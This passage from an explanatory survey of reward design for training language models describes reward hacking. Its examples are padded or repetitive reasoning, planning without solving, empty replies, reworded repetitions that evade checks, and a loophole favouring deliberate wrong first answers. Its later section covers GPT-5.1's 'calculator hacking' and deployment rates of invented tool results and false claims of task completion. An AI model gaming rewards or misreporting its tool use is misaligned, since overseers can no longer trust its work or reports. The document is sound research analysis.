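A designer might try to solve the problem by penalising length or averaging the scores. Gao and colleagues tested both ideas without training a model. They took a correct solution to a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards and padded it in three ways: with meaningless steps such as "Step done", with copies of a step from the middle, and with copies of the final sentence. They compared the returns of the padded solutions with that of the original.

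Even with a length penalty subtracted for each step, padded solutions got a higher return in the tests with meaningless steps and copied middle steps. So did solutions padded with copies of the final sentence, once there were enough copies. Like the flat penalty on the bicycle's moves, a length penalty works only if it is large enough. Here it would have to be at least as large as the extra step's score, and most useful steps would then no longer raise the return either.

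Dividing the total by the number of steps worked better, but it failed when the model repeated the final sentence enough times. The average rises whenever the model adds a step that scores above it. For example, four steps that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.95 average about 0.79. Ten more copies of the last step raise the average to about 0.90 without improving the solution.

### Models that planned but never solved

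In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues try to explain why process reward models (PRMs) work for choosing between finished solutions but not for training. DeepSeek had already listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in developing R1, a much larger reasoning model.

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on human-labelled steps, and it could score incorrect steps negatively. Extra steps therefore didn't automatically add reward, but summing the scores still caused problems.

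One response in their training data had nine steps. The first three planned the solution and scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six carried it out and scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The total was 2.54, but it would have been 2.71 if the model had stopped after the plan. If each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, all three planning steps get positive credit and all six solving steps get negative credit, including the correct ones. Training on this response makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to solve.

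The trained models learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. When asked to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms, one model wrote seven steps about which identities to use. The last step described adding the results to get the final value, but the model never calculated anything.

Planning is often useful, and the PRM was probably right to score those steps highly. But a good plan could compensate for a bad solution, and the model risked losing reward as soon as it tried to carry out the plan.

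### The minimum in place of the sum

When people use a PRM to choose between finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step, since one wrong step can make the rest wrong. Cheng and colleagues apply this rule during training in a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In the example above, the seventh step has the worst score, −0.70, so the first seven steps each get −0.70. The model therefore becomes less likely to produce either the plan or the faulty solution.

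The program approximates this rule by multiplying each score r_i by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i/T) / [exp(−r_1/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)].

The weights add up to 1, and steps with lower scores get larger weights. As T approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step, so the sum of the weighted scores approaches the lowest score. The researchers used T = 0.1. The rest of the training program can still add up rewards as before.

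With this rule, five steps at 0.9 have a value of 0.9, and so do fifteen. Another step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

Training with the sum collapsed after 25 updates, even when a tenth of the problems also had an outcome reward. After 80 updates, average accuracy on five maths tests was around 30 per cent, compared with 39.5 for the untrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training with the minimum raised accuracy to 49.3 per cent using the PRM alone, compared with 48.3 for an outcome reward on every problem. The PRM-based methods also needed about 30 per cent as many updates as the outcome reward to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the five tests.

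The best result, 53.3 per cent, came from the minimum rule with an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems. Most of its lead over the outcome reward alone came from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 against 60.0. On the other four tests, it averaged 46.0 against 45.3. The same combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other base models, with the gains spread over more of the tests. The advantage is therefore probably real, but smaller than the overall lead on the first model.

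### Solutions with one step or none

The minimum rule removed the incentive to add steps, but some of the models then wrote too few.

One version failed because of its baseline. Training methods often subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, so that only better-than-expected responses become more likely. Cheng and colleagues had the model write several responses to each problem. In this version, they subtracted the other responses' average reward per step from each step's reward, so a response with more steps had the baseline subtracted more often.

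Suppose the other responses have three steps each and a minimum score of 0.6, which averages 0.2 per step. Another response with the same minimum is left with 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 0 if it has three steps, −0.6 if it has six, and 0.4 if it has one.

The program treated every blank line as the end of a step. The model learned to stop leaving blank lines, so its whole solution counted as one step and the PRM could no longer score steps separately. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

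With the PRM as the only source of reward, the models stopped solving problems and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. In the main experiment, this began after about 270 updates. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the PRM scoring each step from the text so far, which means that the score for a harmless opening remark doesn't reflect whether anything follows. The minimum rule may add to the problem, because once a model has a high score, continuing can't raise its reward and a mistake may lower it. Giving an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure in that experiment.

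An outcome reward didn't always prevent padding. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards. After 361 updates, some responses with correct answers became long and highly repetitive. The program that checked answers still rewarded them, and accuracy collapsed within five updates. Treating repetitive responses as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in slightly different words that the repetition check missed.

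### Averaging led to more steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested an average of step scores in actual training. Their PRM writes an explanation for each step, marks the step as correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the answer. It doesn't need to know the right answer. In one of their reward rules, a solution with n steps, of which k were correct, earned

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × verdict,

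where the verdict was 1 if the PRM accepted the answer and 0 if it didn't.

A solution can earn at most 1 under this rule, however long it is, but the number of steps still rose throughout training. After 80 rounds, the model solved one example problem in 19 steps. After 270 rounds, it used 39 steps for the same problem and broke simple additions into several intermediate calculations. This rule led to the lowest accuracy of the four reward rules that Rahman and colleagues compared.

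The extra steps raise the reward because they dilute the errors. If two of 19 steps are wrong, the first part of the reward is about 0.358. Adding 20 easy, correct steps raises it to about 0.379. The training method probably magnified this small gain. It compares 16 solutions to the same problem by subtracting their average reward from each one's reward and dividing by the spread. If the PRM accepts all 16 answers, their rewards differ only through the share of correct steps, so the spread is small and dividing by it turns small differences into large ones.

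Averaging removes the reward for length itself, but a model can still raise its average by padding its reasoning with easy steps. The model also controls what counts as a step. It can divide the same reasoning into five steps or fifty, whereas the simulated bicycle couldn't change how often the program gave it a reward.

Following earlier work, Rahman and colleagues used a different rule, which gave each of a solution's n steps a reward of 1/n if it was correct and −1/n if it wasn't. Without a separate penalty to control the number of steps, the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. The method also subtracted the average reward per step from every step, much like the faulty baseline in PURE, and this favoured correct solutions with fewer steps. Before the subtraction, ten correct steps and one correct step both earn a total of 1. If the average is 0.1, the ten steps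 are left with a total of 0, while the single step keeps 0.9.

A rule that doesn't directly reward extra steps can still encourage them if the PRM makes mistakes on long solutions. Another of Rahman and colleagues' methods made correct steps in accepted solutions more likely and incorrect steps in rejected solutions less likely. Without a penalty for adding steps, the number of steps grew sharply. The researchers found that the PRM had trouble judging long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect.

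The process reward model (PRM) still examined each step, but the language model received a single reward for the whole solution, based only on the PRM's final verdict. With this reward, the language model averaged 47.4 per cent accuracy on six maths tests, compared with 43.9 per cent with a reward based on the known answers.

At first, the model could get the PRM to accept a solution by adding and solving an unrelated problem. The PRM gave nearly perfect rewards while accuracy on three of the six tests fell almost to zero. The researchers prevented this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

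### Rewards that add up to the chance of success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, kept the sum but changed what each step contributes to it. They call their method conditional reward modelling. For each step t, a model estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at this step, given that it was still on track before. The reward is

log(1 − h(t)),

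which is zero for a step without any risk and negative for all others.

The probability that a whole solution is correct is the product of the probabilities that each step keeps it on track. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the solution's estimated chance of success. If every step has a 2 per cent chance of ruining the solution, five steps have a total reward of −0.10, which corresponds to a 90 per cent chance of success. Fifteen steps have a total of −0.30, or a 74 per cent chance. An ordinary PRM that scores each step 0.98 would give totals of 4.9 and 14.7, so the longer solution would score higher.

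An empty step adds nothing to the reward if the scoring model correctly estimates that the step carries no risk. A useful check can be worthwhile if the model's estimates reflect that the check makes later steps less likely to fail.

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, using the logarithm of the estimated chance of success as the score of each state. But they don't set the final score to zero, so the theorem that shaping preserves optimal policies doesn't protect their method. Setting the final score to zero would make the step rewards always cancel out, leaving the model nothing to learn from without an outcome reward. Their method resists padding because the total reward depends on the scoring model's estimate of the chance that the whole solution is correct.

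They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward, with an ordinary PRM, and with a PRM trained to rank steps against each other. With both PRMs, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell, and responses became very long and repetitive. With the conditional reward, training remained stable, and average accuracy on six maths tests was 48.5 per cent without any known answers, compared with 36.9 for the ordinary PRM and 43.7 for an outcome reward. Its largest lead over the outcome reward was on AIME24, at 43.3 per cent against 30.0, a difference of only four correct answers on a test of 30 problems.

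The conditional rewards differ from the PRMs' rewards in two ways, either of which could have prevented the padding. The conditional rewards can't be positive, and the scoring model has learned to make its estimates of each step agree with the final result.

A reward that is never positive can also encourage a model to stop too early, just as a penalty per step can make a robot enter the nearest pit. Zhang and colleagues' scoring model should penalise a response that never reaches an answer, because it learns to give failed solutions a low chance of success. But like the PRM in PURE, it scores each step using only the text so far, so the score can't depend on whether anything follows. The model in PURE started exploiting this after about 270 updates, so a stable run doesn't rule out the same failure in longer training.

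## Language models paid for critiques, reflection and length

A language model can earn reward for the points in a critique, the length of its reasoning or its attempts to correct itself, whether or not they are useful. The same is true of the steps of a solution.

### A judge that made too many criticisms

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of responses to the same request. The judge critiques both responses and then names the better one. Developers can use its verdicts as rewards when training other models.

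The usual reward for a judge depends only on whether it picks which of two responses people preferred. A guess is right half the time, so a judge can often get this reward with a poor critique. Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with human ones and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in about 26 per cent of the cases where it chose correctly. The figure was 44 per cent for one judge with 7 billion parameters.

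They therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human reviewer. At first they measured this by recall, the share of the human's points that also appear in the judge's critique. The judge learned to write too many criticisms. Its training reward went up, but it did worse on benchmarks.

The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Recall, as calculated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with 46 of the labels, more than any other measure they tried. But a critique can have perfect recall and still be full of wrong or trivial points. This matters little until a judge is trained on recall and learns to write such critiques.

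The obvious repair is to count the unmatched points too. Precision is the share of the judge's points that match a human one, and F1 combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a human reviewer made four points.

| Judge's critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points, of which 3 match | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 points, of which 4 match | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
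| 1 point, which matches | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| The same point 4 times, counted once | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| The same point 4 times, counted as 4 matches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With recall, the list of 20 points beats the careful critique in the first row. With F1, it scores less than half as much.

F1 also failed when training ran longer. The judge repeated identical criticisms, and its responses became excessively long. The reward for its critiques kept rising while the reward for choosing the right response fell.

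Repetition shouldn't raise F1 if the scorer counts correctly. But the scorer was another language model, GPT-5 mini, and a separate trained model, MetaRM, predicted the reward for requests without a human critique. Either may have counted repeated points as additional matches, as in the last row of the table. Wang and colleagues don't say which one the judge exploited.

They fixed this by having the scorer first check whether the critique repeats a point and give it an F1 of zero if it does, so the judge loses its reward for repeating itself. A judge might still get round the check by rewording its points, as one of Cheng and colleagues' maths models did, but that should be harder when the scorer compares meanings instead of looking for identical text.

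The final reward also limits the bonus for a critique. The judge gets nothing for its critique if it chooses the wrong response. If it chooses the right one, it gets 1, plus a fixed bonus of at most 1 if its F1 is above 0.5. The judge can still pad its critique. If it matches all four human points and adds seven useless ones, its F1 is 0.53 and it keeps the bonus.

A judge with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.4 per cent on seven benchmarks when it could receive the critique bonus only after a correct choice, compared with 61.6 per cent without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4.) When the judge could also receive the bonus after a wrong choice, it averaged 62.8 per cent, and its training reward stagnated or fell in the later stages.

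The researchers also used the judge to train a chat model, which won 52 per cent of comparisons with a model trained using an outcome-only judge, lost 39 per cent, and gave shorter responses. They give no figures for the two failures or for the effect of the repetition check, so it is unclear how serious the failures were or how much the check contributed.

### Lower penalties for longer wrong answers

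In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) made the reward depend directly on length. They wanted a model to answer briefly when it could solve a problem and think for longer when it couldn't, so longer answers received a smaller reward when correct and a smaller penalty when wrong.

They started with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and first trained it on long solutions written by a reasoning model. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a response of L tokens (words or pieces of words) had the reward

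r_end + ½(r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL/L_max)),

where L_max is the limit of 14,336 tokens. For correct answers, r_start was 2 and r_end was 1. For wrong answers, they were −10 and 0. A response that reached the limit got −10.

| Length | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| A quarter of the limit | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| Half the limit | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters of the limit | 1.15 | −1.46 |
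| Just below the limit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| At the limit | −10.00 | −10.00 |

Suppose a model has used a quarter of its token limit and adds useless text until it has used three quarters. This padding lowers its reward by 0.71 if its answer is correct and raises it by 7.07 if the answer is wrong. Padding therefore raises the expected reward whenever the probability that the answer is correct is below 10/11, about 91 per cent. The same threshold applies to any extension that stays below the limit, because the reward for wrong answers rises ten times as fast as the reward for correct ones falls.

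At first, the reward worked as Yeo and colleagues intended. Response length and training accuracy were more stable than with a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer, and benchmark results improved. But with enough training, the model began lengthening its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The researchers found that the reward pushed length up more strongly when training accuracy was low, which is consistent with how the reward is calculated.

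They added a penalty for repetition. A program finds 40-token sequences that have already appeared in the response and subtracts 0.05 from the reward for every token in the repeated text. Copying a 200-token paragraph therefore lowers the reward by 10 before discounting, as much as the harshest penalty for a wrong answer. With this penalty, responses were shorter and benchmark results were better.

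The penalty worked best when it applied mainly to tokens close to the repetition. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the model scored 57.8 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 55.7 per cent without discounting and 50.4 per cent before reinforcement learning.

In one run, the reward for a correct answer rose with length from 0 to 10, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Length increased explosively despite the repetition penalty. The model finished within the limit less often, and its benchmark results got worse.

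In two other runs, the researchers kept the penalties for wrong answers the same and changed only the reward for correct ones. Responses were longer when correct answers earned 5 to 6 than when they earned 9 to 10. The threshold for useless padding is 10/11 in both cases, so padding alone doesn't explain this difference. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid risk, and that a lower reward for correct answers meant it had to be more confident before it answered.

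*Gazal-R1* (2025) used the same kind of reward to train a medical model, whose responses gradually became longer. The paper interprets this as a sign of more thorough reasoning. It may be, but length is weak evidence here, because the reward penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, regardless of their content.

### What counting "wait" measures

A designer who wants a model to check its work might reward reflection instead of length. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me double-check" before they reconsider a step, and such phrases are easy to count automatically. But if each "wait" earned 0.1, a model could collect the reward by writing the word without reconsidering anything.

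*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that shows why counting the word "wait" is a poor measure of reflection, even when nobody rewards the count. A model converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates writes "wait" when it notices that its formula divides by zero, and then finds the angle from the point's position instead. After reaching the correct answer, it writes "wait" twice more, checks the answer in other ways and gives the same answer again. All three uses add equally to the count, although only the first led to a change of method.

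A model can improve without using reflective words more often. Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct answers and tracked five such words, including "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0 to 77.4 per cent, but the model did not use these words noticeably more often.

In another experiment, they lowered the discount factor for the correctness reward from 1 to 0.99 per token, so the reward hardly reached the early steps of a long solution. The model wrote "alternatively" more often and gave up on approaches too quickly. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.9 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent without the discount. A reward for each use of "alternatively" would therefore have favoured the less accurate model.

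Reflection can still be useful, though a good deal of it may be unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues found a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes the moments just before the model writes "wait" from similar moments when it carries on. Strengthening this pattern improved benchmark performance by up to 12 per cent. Weakening it shortened responses by more than 32 per cent without a significant loss of performance.

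They also found that models reflect, though rarely, before any training in reasoning, and often use words other than "wait" when they do. One such model wrote "reconsider", which a count of "wait" would miss.

### Paying for improvement

A reward for self-correction can instead depend on what the correction achieves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, SCoRe. The model answers a problem, then answers again after being told to correct any errors. It isn't told whether there are any.

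When the researchers rewarded only a correct second answer, the model learned to write the best first answer it could and then barely change it. On the training problems, this could earn as much reward as learning to correct mistakes.

SCoRe rewards both answers for being correct and adds a bonus for the change between them:

α(r_2 − r_1),

where r_1 and r_2 are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. The following table compares this bonus, with α = 2, with a hypothetical bonus of 2 for any revision. It assumes that the model rewrites its solution each time.

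| First and second answers | No bonus | 2 for any revision | 2 × change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong, then correct | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct, then correct | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct, then wrong | 1 | 3 | −1 |

A bonus for any revision gives the model a reason to rewrite even correct answers, and the bonus is just as large when the rewrite introduces an error. SCoRe's bonus is zero when a revision leaves correctness unchanged and negative when it makes a correct answer wrong. With more than two attempts, the bonuses and penalties for switching back and forth between correct and wrong answers would cancel out.

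Kumar and colleagues tested SCoRe on maths problems with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Before training, the model got 52.6 per cent right at the first attempt and only 41.4 per cent at the second, because it corrected a wrong answer on 4.6 per cent of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8 per cent. After training, it got 60.0 per cent right at the first attempt and 64.4 per cent at the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 5.8 per cent of the problems and changed a right one to a wrong one on 1.4 per cent, so most of the improvement in self-correction came from leaving correct answers alone.

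Without the bonus, first-attempt accuracy was also 60.0 per cent and second-attempt accuracy was 62.6, so the bonus added 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. The rest of the gain came from other parts of the method, including a first stage of training that improves the second answer while keeping the first close to the original model's.

### Whether a worse first answer can earn more

The table also reveals a loophole. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 3, and two correct answers earn only 2. Rearranging the total reward shows when this happens:

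r_1 + r_2 + α(r_2 − r_1) = (1 − α)r_1 + (1 + α)r_2.

If α is greater than 1, a correct first answer lowers the total. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1, so a model that can answer correctly on its first try could get a higher total by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it.

The bonus is a difference between scores, as in potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the reward for the first answer's score. A model that starts with a correct answer never receives α for it, whereas a model that starts with a wrong answer can earn α by correcting it. Giving α for a correct first answer as well would remove the incentive to start with a wrong one. But a correct final answer would then bring the same total bonus whether or not the first answer was wrong, so the reward would no longer favour self-correction.

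A deliberate mistake yields more expected reward than two correct answers only if the model fixes it with a probability above 2/(1 + α), which is about 67 per cent at α = 2 but only 18 per cent at α = 10. After training, the model fixed 14.5 per cent of its wrong first answers in maths. Deliberate mistakes should be easier to fix than genuine ones, but a model would have to learn this during training, and a penalty for drifting away from the original model discourages the necessary exploration.

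The maths results show no sign of deliberate mistakes, because first-attempt accuracy was the same with and without the bonus. In a separate test of 164 programming problems, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7 to 64.6 per cent. The fall amounts to two problems, too few to suggest deliberate mistakes. The researchers didn't train a version without the bonus on programming, so the test can't show whether the bonus made first attempts worse than they would otherwise have been.

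### Paying for a correct verdict on an objection

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, directly reward a form of self-checking. Their model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its own answer. It must judge whether the answer proposed in the objection is correct before it gives a final answer.

The main rewards are 1 for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. The model loses 0.5 if it abandons a correct first answer, or if its first answer was wrong, the objection gave the right one and its final answer is still wrong. If the first answer and the objection are both wrong, a correct final answer earns 2 instead of 1, because the model has to work it out afresh.

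The model receives the 0.4 reward only if it judges the objection correctly, and the objection itself is not rewarded. The model judges only once per question, so it can't increase its reward by adding further checks.

This reward narrowly avoids SCoRe's loophole. A model that starts with a correct answer, rules correctly on the objection and keeps its answer earns 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4. A model that deliberately starts with a wrong answer can earn at most the same, 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, and only if the objection is also wrong.

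Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B in this way. Before training, both models often gave in when challenged. When the model was right and the challenger was wrong, Qwen ended on the correct answer in 53.3 per cent of cases and Gemma in 25.1 per cent. When the challenger was right and the model was wrong, the figures were 84.1 and 93.2 per cent.

After training, the models abandoned correct answers less often than versions trained in other ways, by an average of 25.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 for Gemma-2 9B across 11 challengers. Their first-answer accuracy didn't fall. Models that the researchers trained with SCoRe gave up correct answers about as often as the original models did. SCoRe teaches a model to revise its answer after a general instruction, so it may not prepare the model for a specific argument against that answer.

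A further test removed the content of the objections and the rewards that depended on it. This eliminated between half and two thirds of the improvement, so the models did benefit from judging actual arguments. The rest may just reflect a greater tendency to stick to an answer.

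## GPT-5.1 and rewards for using a tool

A language model rewarded for calling a tool can call it without getting anything useful, just as a model rewarded for writing "wait" can write it without reconsidering anything. OpenAI found this kind of behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model in ChatGPT.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking". *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (2025) traces it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. Calculator hacking made up most of the deceptive behaviour that OpenAI measured in the deployed model.

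A search is supposed to bring in information the model doesn't have. The bug rewarded use of the search tool whether or not it served that purpose, and the model learned to use the tool without searching. But in its account, OpenAI doesn't give the reward formula or report that the reward rose with each call or that responses grew longer. The case is therefore evidence that such a reward can produce tool use that doesn't serve the tool's purpose, but not that it makes a model loop or stall. The explanation also rests on OpenAI's own investigation, and there is no published comparison with a model trained without the bug.

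### How often it happened

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured calculator hacking in successive models. They analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the last response in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For calculator hacking and other forms of misalignment, it also read the reasoning behind the response. The reasoning matters because a simple count of browser calls would include those that served no real purpose.

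According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the comparison. OpenAI shows this only in a chart, but the rate was presumably above 322 per 100,000 responses, which is how often GPT-5.4 presented facts as true when its reasoning indicated otherwise.

The rate was much lower in GPT-5.2, at 11 per 100,000, and rose to 35 in GPT-5.4. The table below compares this rate with those of three other kinds of misbehaviour and includes the researchers' forecasts for GPT-5.4.

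| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Falsely claiming to have completed the task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

A bug fix by OpenAI would explain the fall after GPT-5.1, although other changes between the two models could also have contributed. By GPT-5.4, calculator hacking made up about 3 per cent of the misalignment the graders flagged.

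The later increase is harder to explain. The samples contained about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4, so the rates correspond to roughly 22 and 246 cases. The difference in rates is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that training rewarded the behaviour again. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI also changes its models' standing instructions during deployment, which may affect the rates.

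All these figures come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and they exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files. The rates could be different in other traffic.

### Finding it before release

OpenAI's usual test prompts for disallowed content come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so they can easily miss a failure that a new model introduces. Williams and colleagues therefore tested a method that replays ordinary conversations. They take a conversation with the previous model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. A program then searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimate how common each known kind will be.

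The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.1 only after its release, but found that it would have revealed calculator hacking beforehand. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases.

OpenAI also had GPT-5.1 continue conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Calculator hacking occurred at about the same rate as in actual use. The model had evidently learned a habit that ordinary requests could trigger, without an earlier example in the conversation or a prompt designed to provoke it.

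The same method gave a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, which was about 21 times too low and the largest error for any of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would stay the same would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2.

To find out why their forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own users' conversations and compared the results with its original responses. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference had to come from how the simulation ran the model or its tools. They concluded that this setup was the main cause of the calculator hacking error and of most other large errors. They suspect the main problem was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. Calculator hacking may be especially sensitive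 to differences in setup because it depends on how the model uses a tool.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at the model's release, relied on an earlier version of this test. OpenAI concluded that very significant increases in misbehaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. The card's name for calculator hacking, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", suggests that the model may also have benefited from having no sources to cite, but Williams and colleagues' definition doesn't mention a motive.

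OpenAI repeated the test for the next model, GPT-5.5, and found some kinds of misalignment more common than in GPT-5.4 and others less common (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI warned that these estimates, too, were probably biased.

### Why a designer might reward tool use

The reward in GPT-5.1's training was a mistake, but a designer can have a good reason to reward tool use. A model that is bad at searching may get worse answers when it searches, so a reward for correct answers alone can teach it to stop searching before it has had enough practice.

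Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model can answer from memory, search first, or make a pointless tool call and then answer from memory. The following table uses invented numbers to show the average reward for each option, with and without a bonus of 0.2 for using the tool at least once.

| What the model does | Chance of a correct answer | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
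|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Searches, without much practice | 30% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Searches, after practice | 70% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Makes a pointless call, then answers from memory | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Without the bonus, a model that hasn't practised searching does better by answering from memory, although with practice it could get 70 per cent right by searching. The bonus makes searching worthwhile from the start, so the model can keep practising. Once it searches well, the designer can remove the bonus, because searching then earns more than answering from memory.

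But the bonus also makes a pointless call worth 0.60, which is more than an unpractised search earns. A larger bonus doesn't help, because it raises both rewards by the same amount. If the model discovers the pointless call early, it may keep making it and never learn to search well. When the designer then removes the bonus, the model has no reason to use the tool.

Paying the bonus only once per response doesn't prevent hollow calls, but, as in the checking task, it removes the reason to repeat them.

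## Models that overthink when no step is paid for

Language models can also learn needless checking when the reward depends only on the final answer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards only for correct answers in the right format. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose during training, but it also wrote more and more words about checking and verifying.

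To see whether the extra checking was useful, the researchers used a program to go through each response sentence by sentence and find where a correct answer first appeared. Checks before that point may have helped the model find the answer, but later ones could at most confirm it. Checking words became more frequent both before and after that point.

The boundary is only approximate, because the right number can turn up in an unfinished calculation or a tentative guess. Counting words is also a rough way to measure checking, as the example with "wait" showed. But there was no bonus, so a bonus can't explain the increase after the first correct answer.

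### Credit for the whole response

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is widely used for reasoning models. As in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, the model writes a group of responses to each problem, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, all divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

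Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem. Four are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other four get 0. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If a correct response reaches the answer in its 15th sentence and then checks it for another 25, all 40 sentences get an advantage of 1. Wei and colleagues argue that GRPO therefore reinforces the useless checks along with the reasoning that solved the problem.

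Training makes useless checks more likely only if they are more common in correct responses than in wrong ones. If two of the four correct responses and two of the four wrong ones contain such checks, their advantages cancel out. If three correct responses and one wrong one contain them, the advantages add up to 3 − 1 = 2, and the checks become more likely.

The researchers found a slight imbalance of this kind early in training. In responses to the same problem, the model repeated its final answer more often when that answer was correct. They don't establish why, but one possible reason is that rechecking usually confirms a correct answer and may change a wrong one.

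GRPO also does little to discourage useless checks on easy problems. If all eight responses are correct, every advantage is zero, regardless of the responses' length.

Rewarding only the outcome permits overthinking but doesn't require it. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) claim in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* that such a reward makes overthinking optimal. In their mathematical model, a problem requires K successful steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. They claim to prove that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal. However, a policy that stops after its Kth successful step always solves the problem, and takes K/p attempts on average, or six if K is 3 and p is 0.5. No policy can succeed more often than that, so the claim is wrong as stated.

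Their argument is more convincing for a model that can't tell whether it has solved the problem. Another check might raise its chance of being correct from 95 to 95.1 per cent. If there is no penalty for length, even that tiny gain makes the check worthwhile.

### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO can also encourage long responses because it divides each response's contribution to the update by the number of tokens, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token is therefore penalised by 0.01 in a 100-token response, but only by 0.001 in a 1,000-token response.

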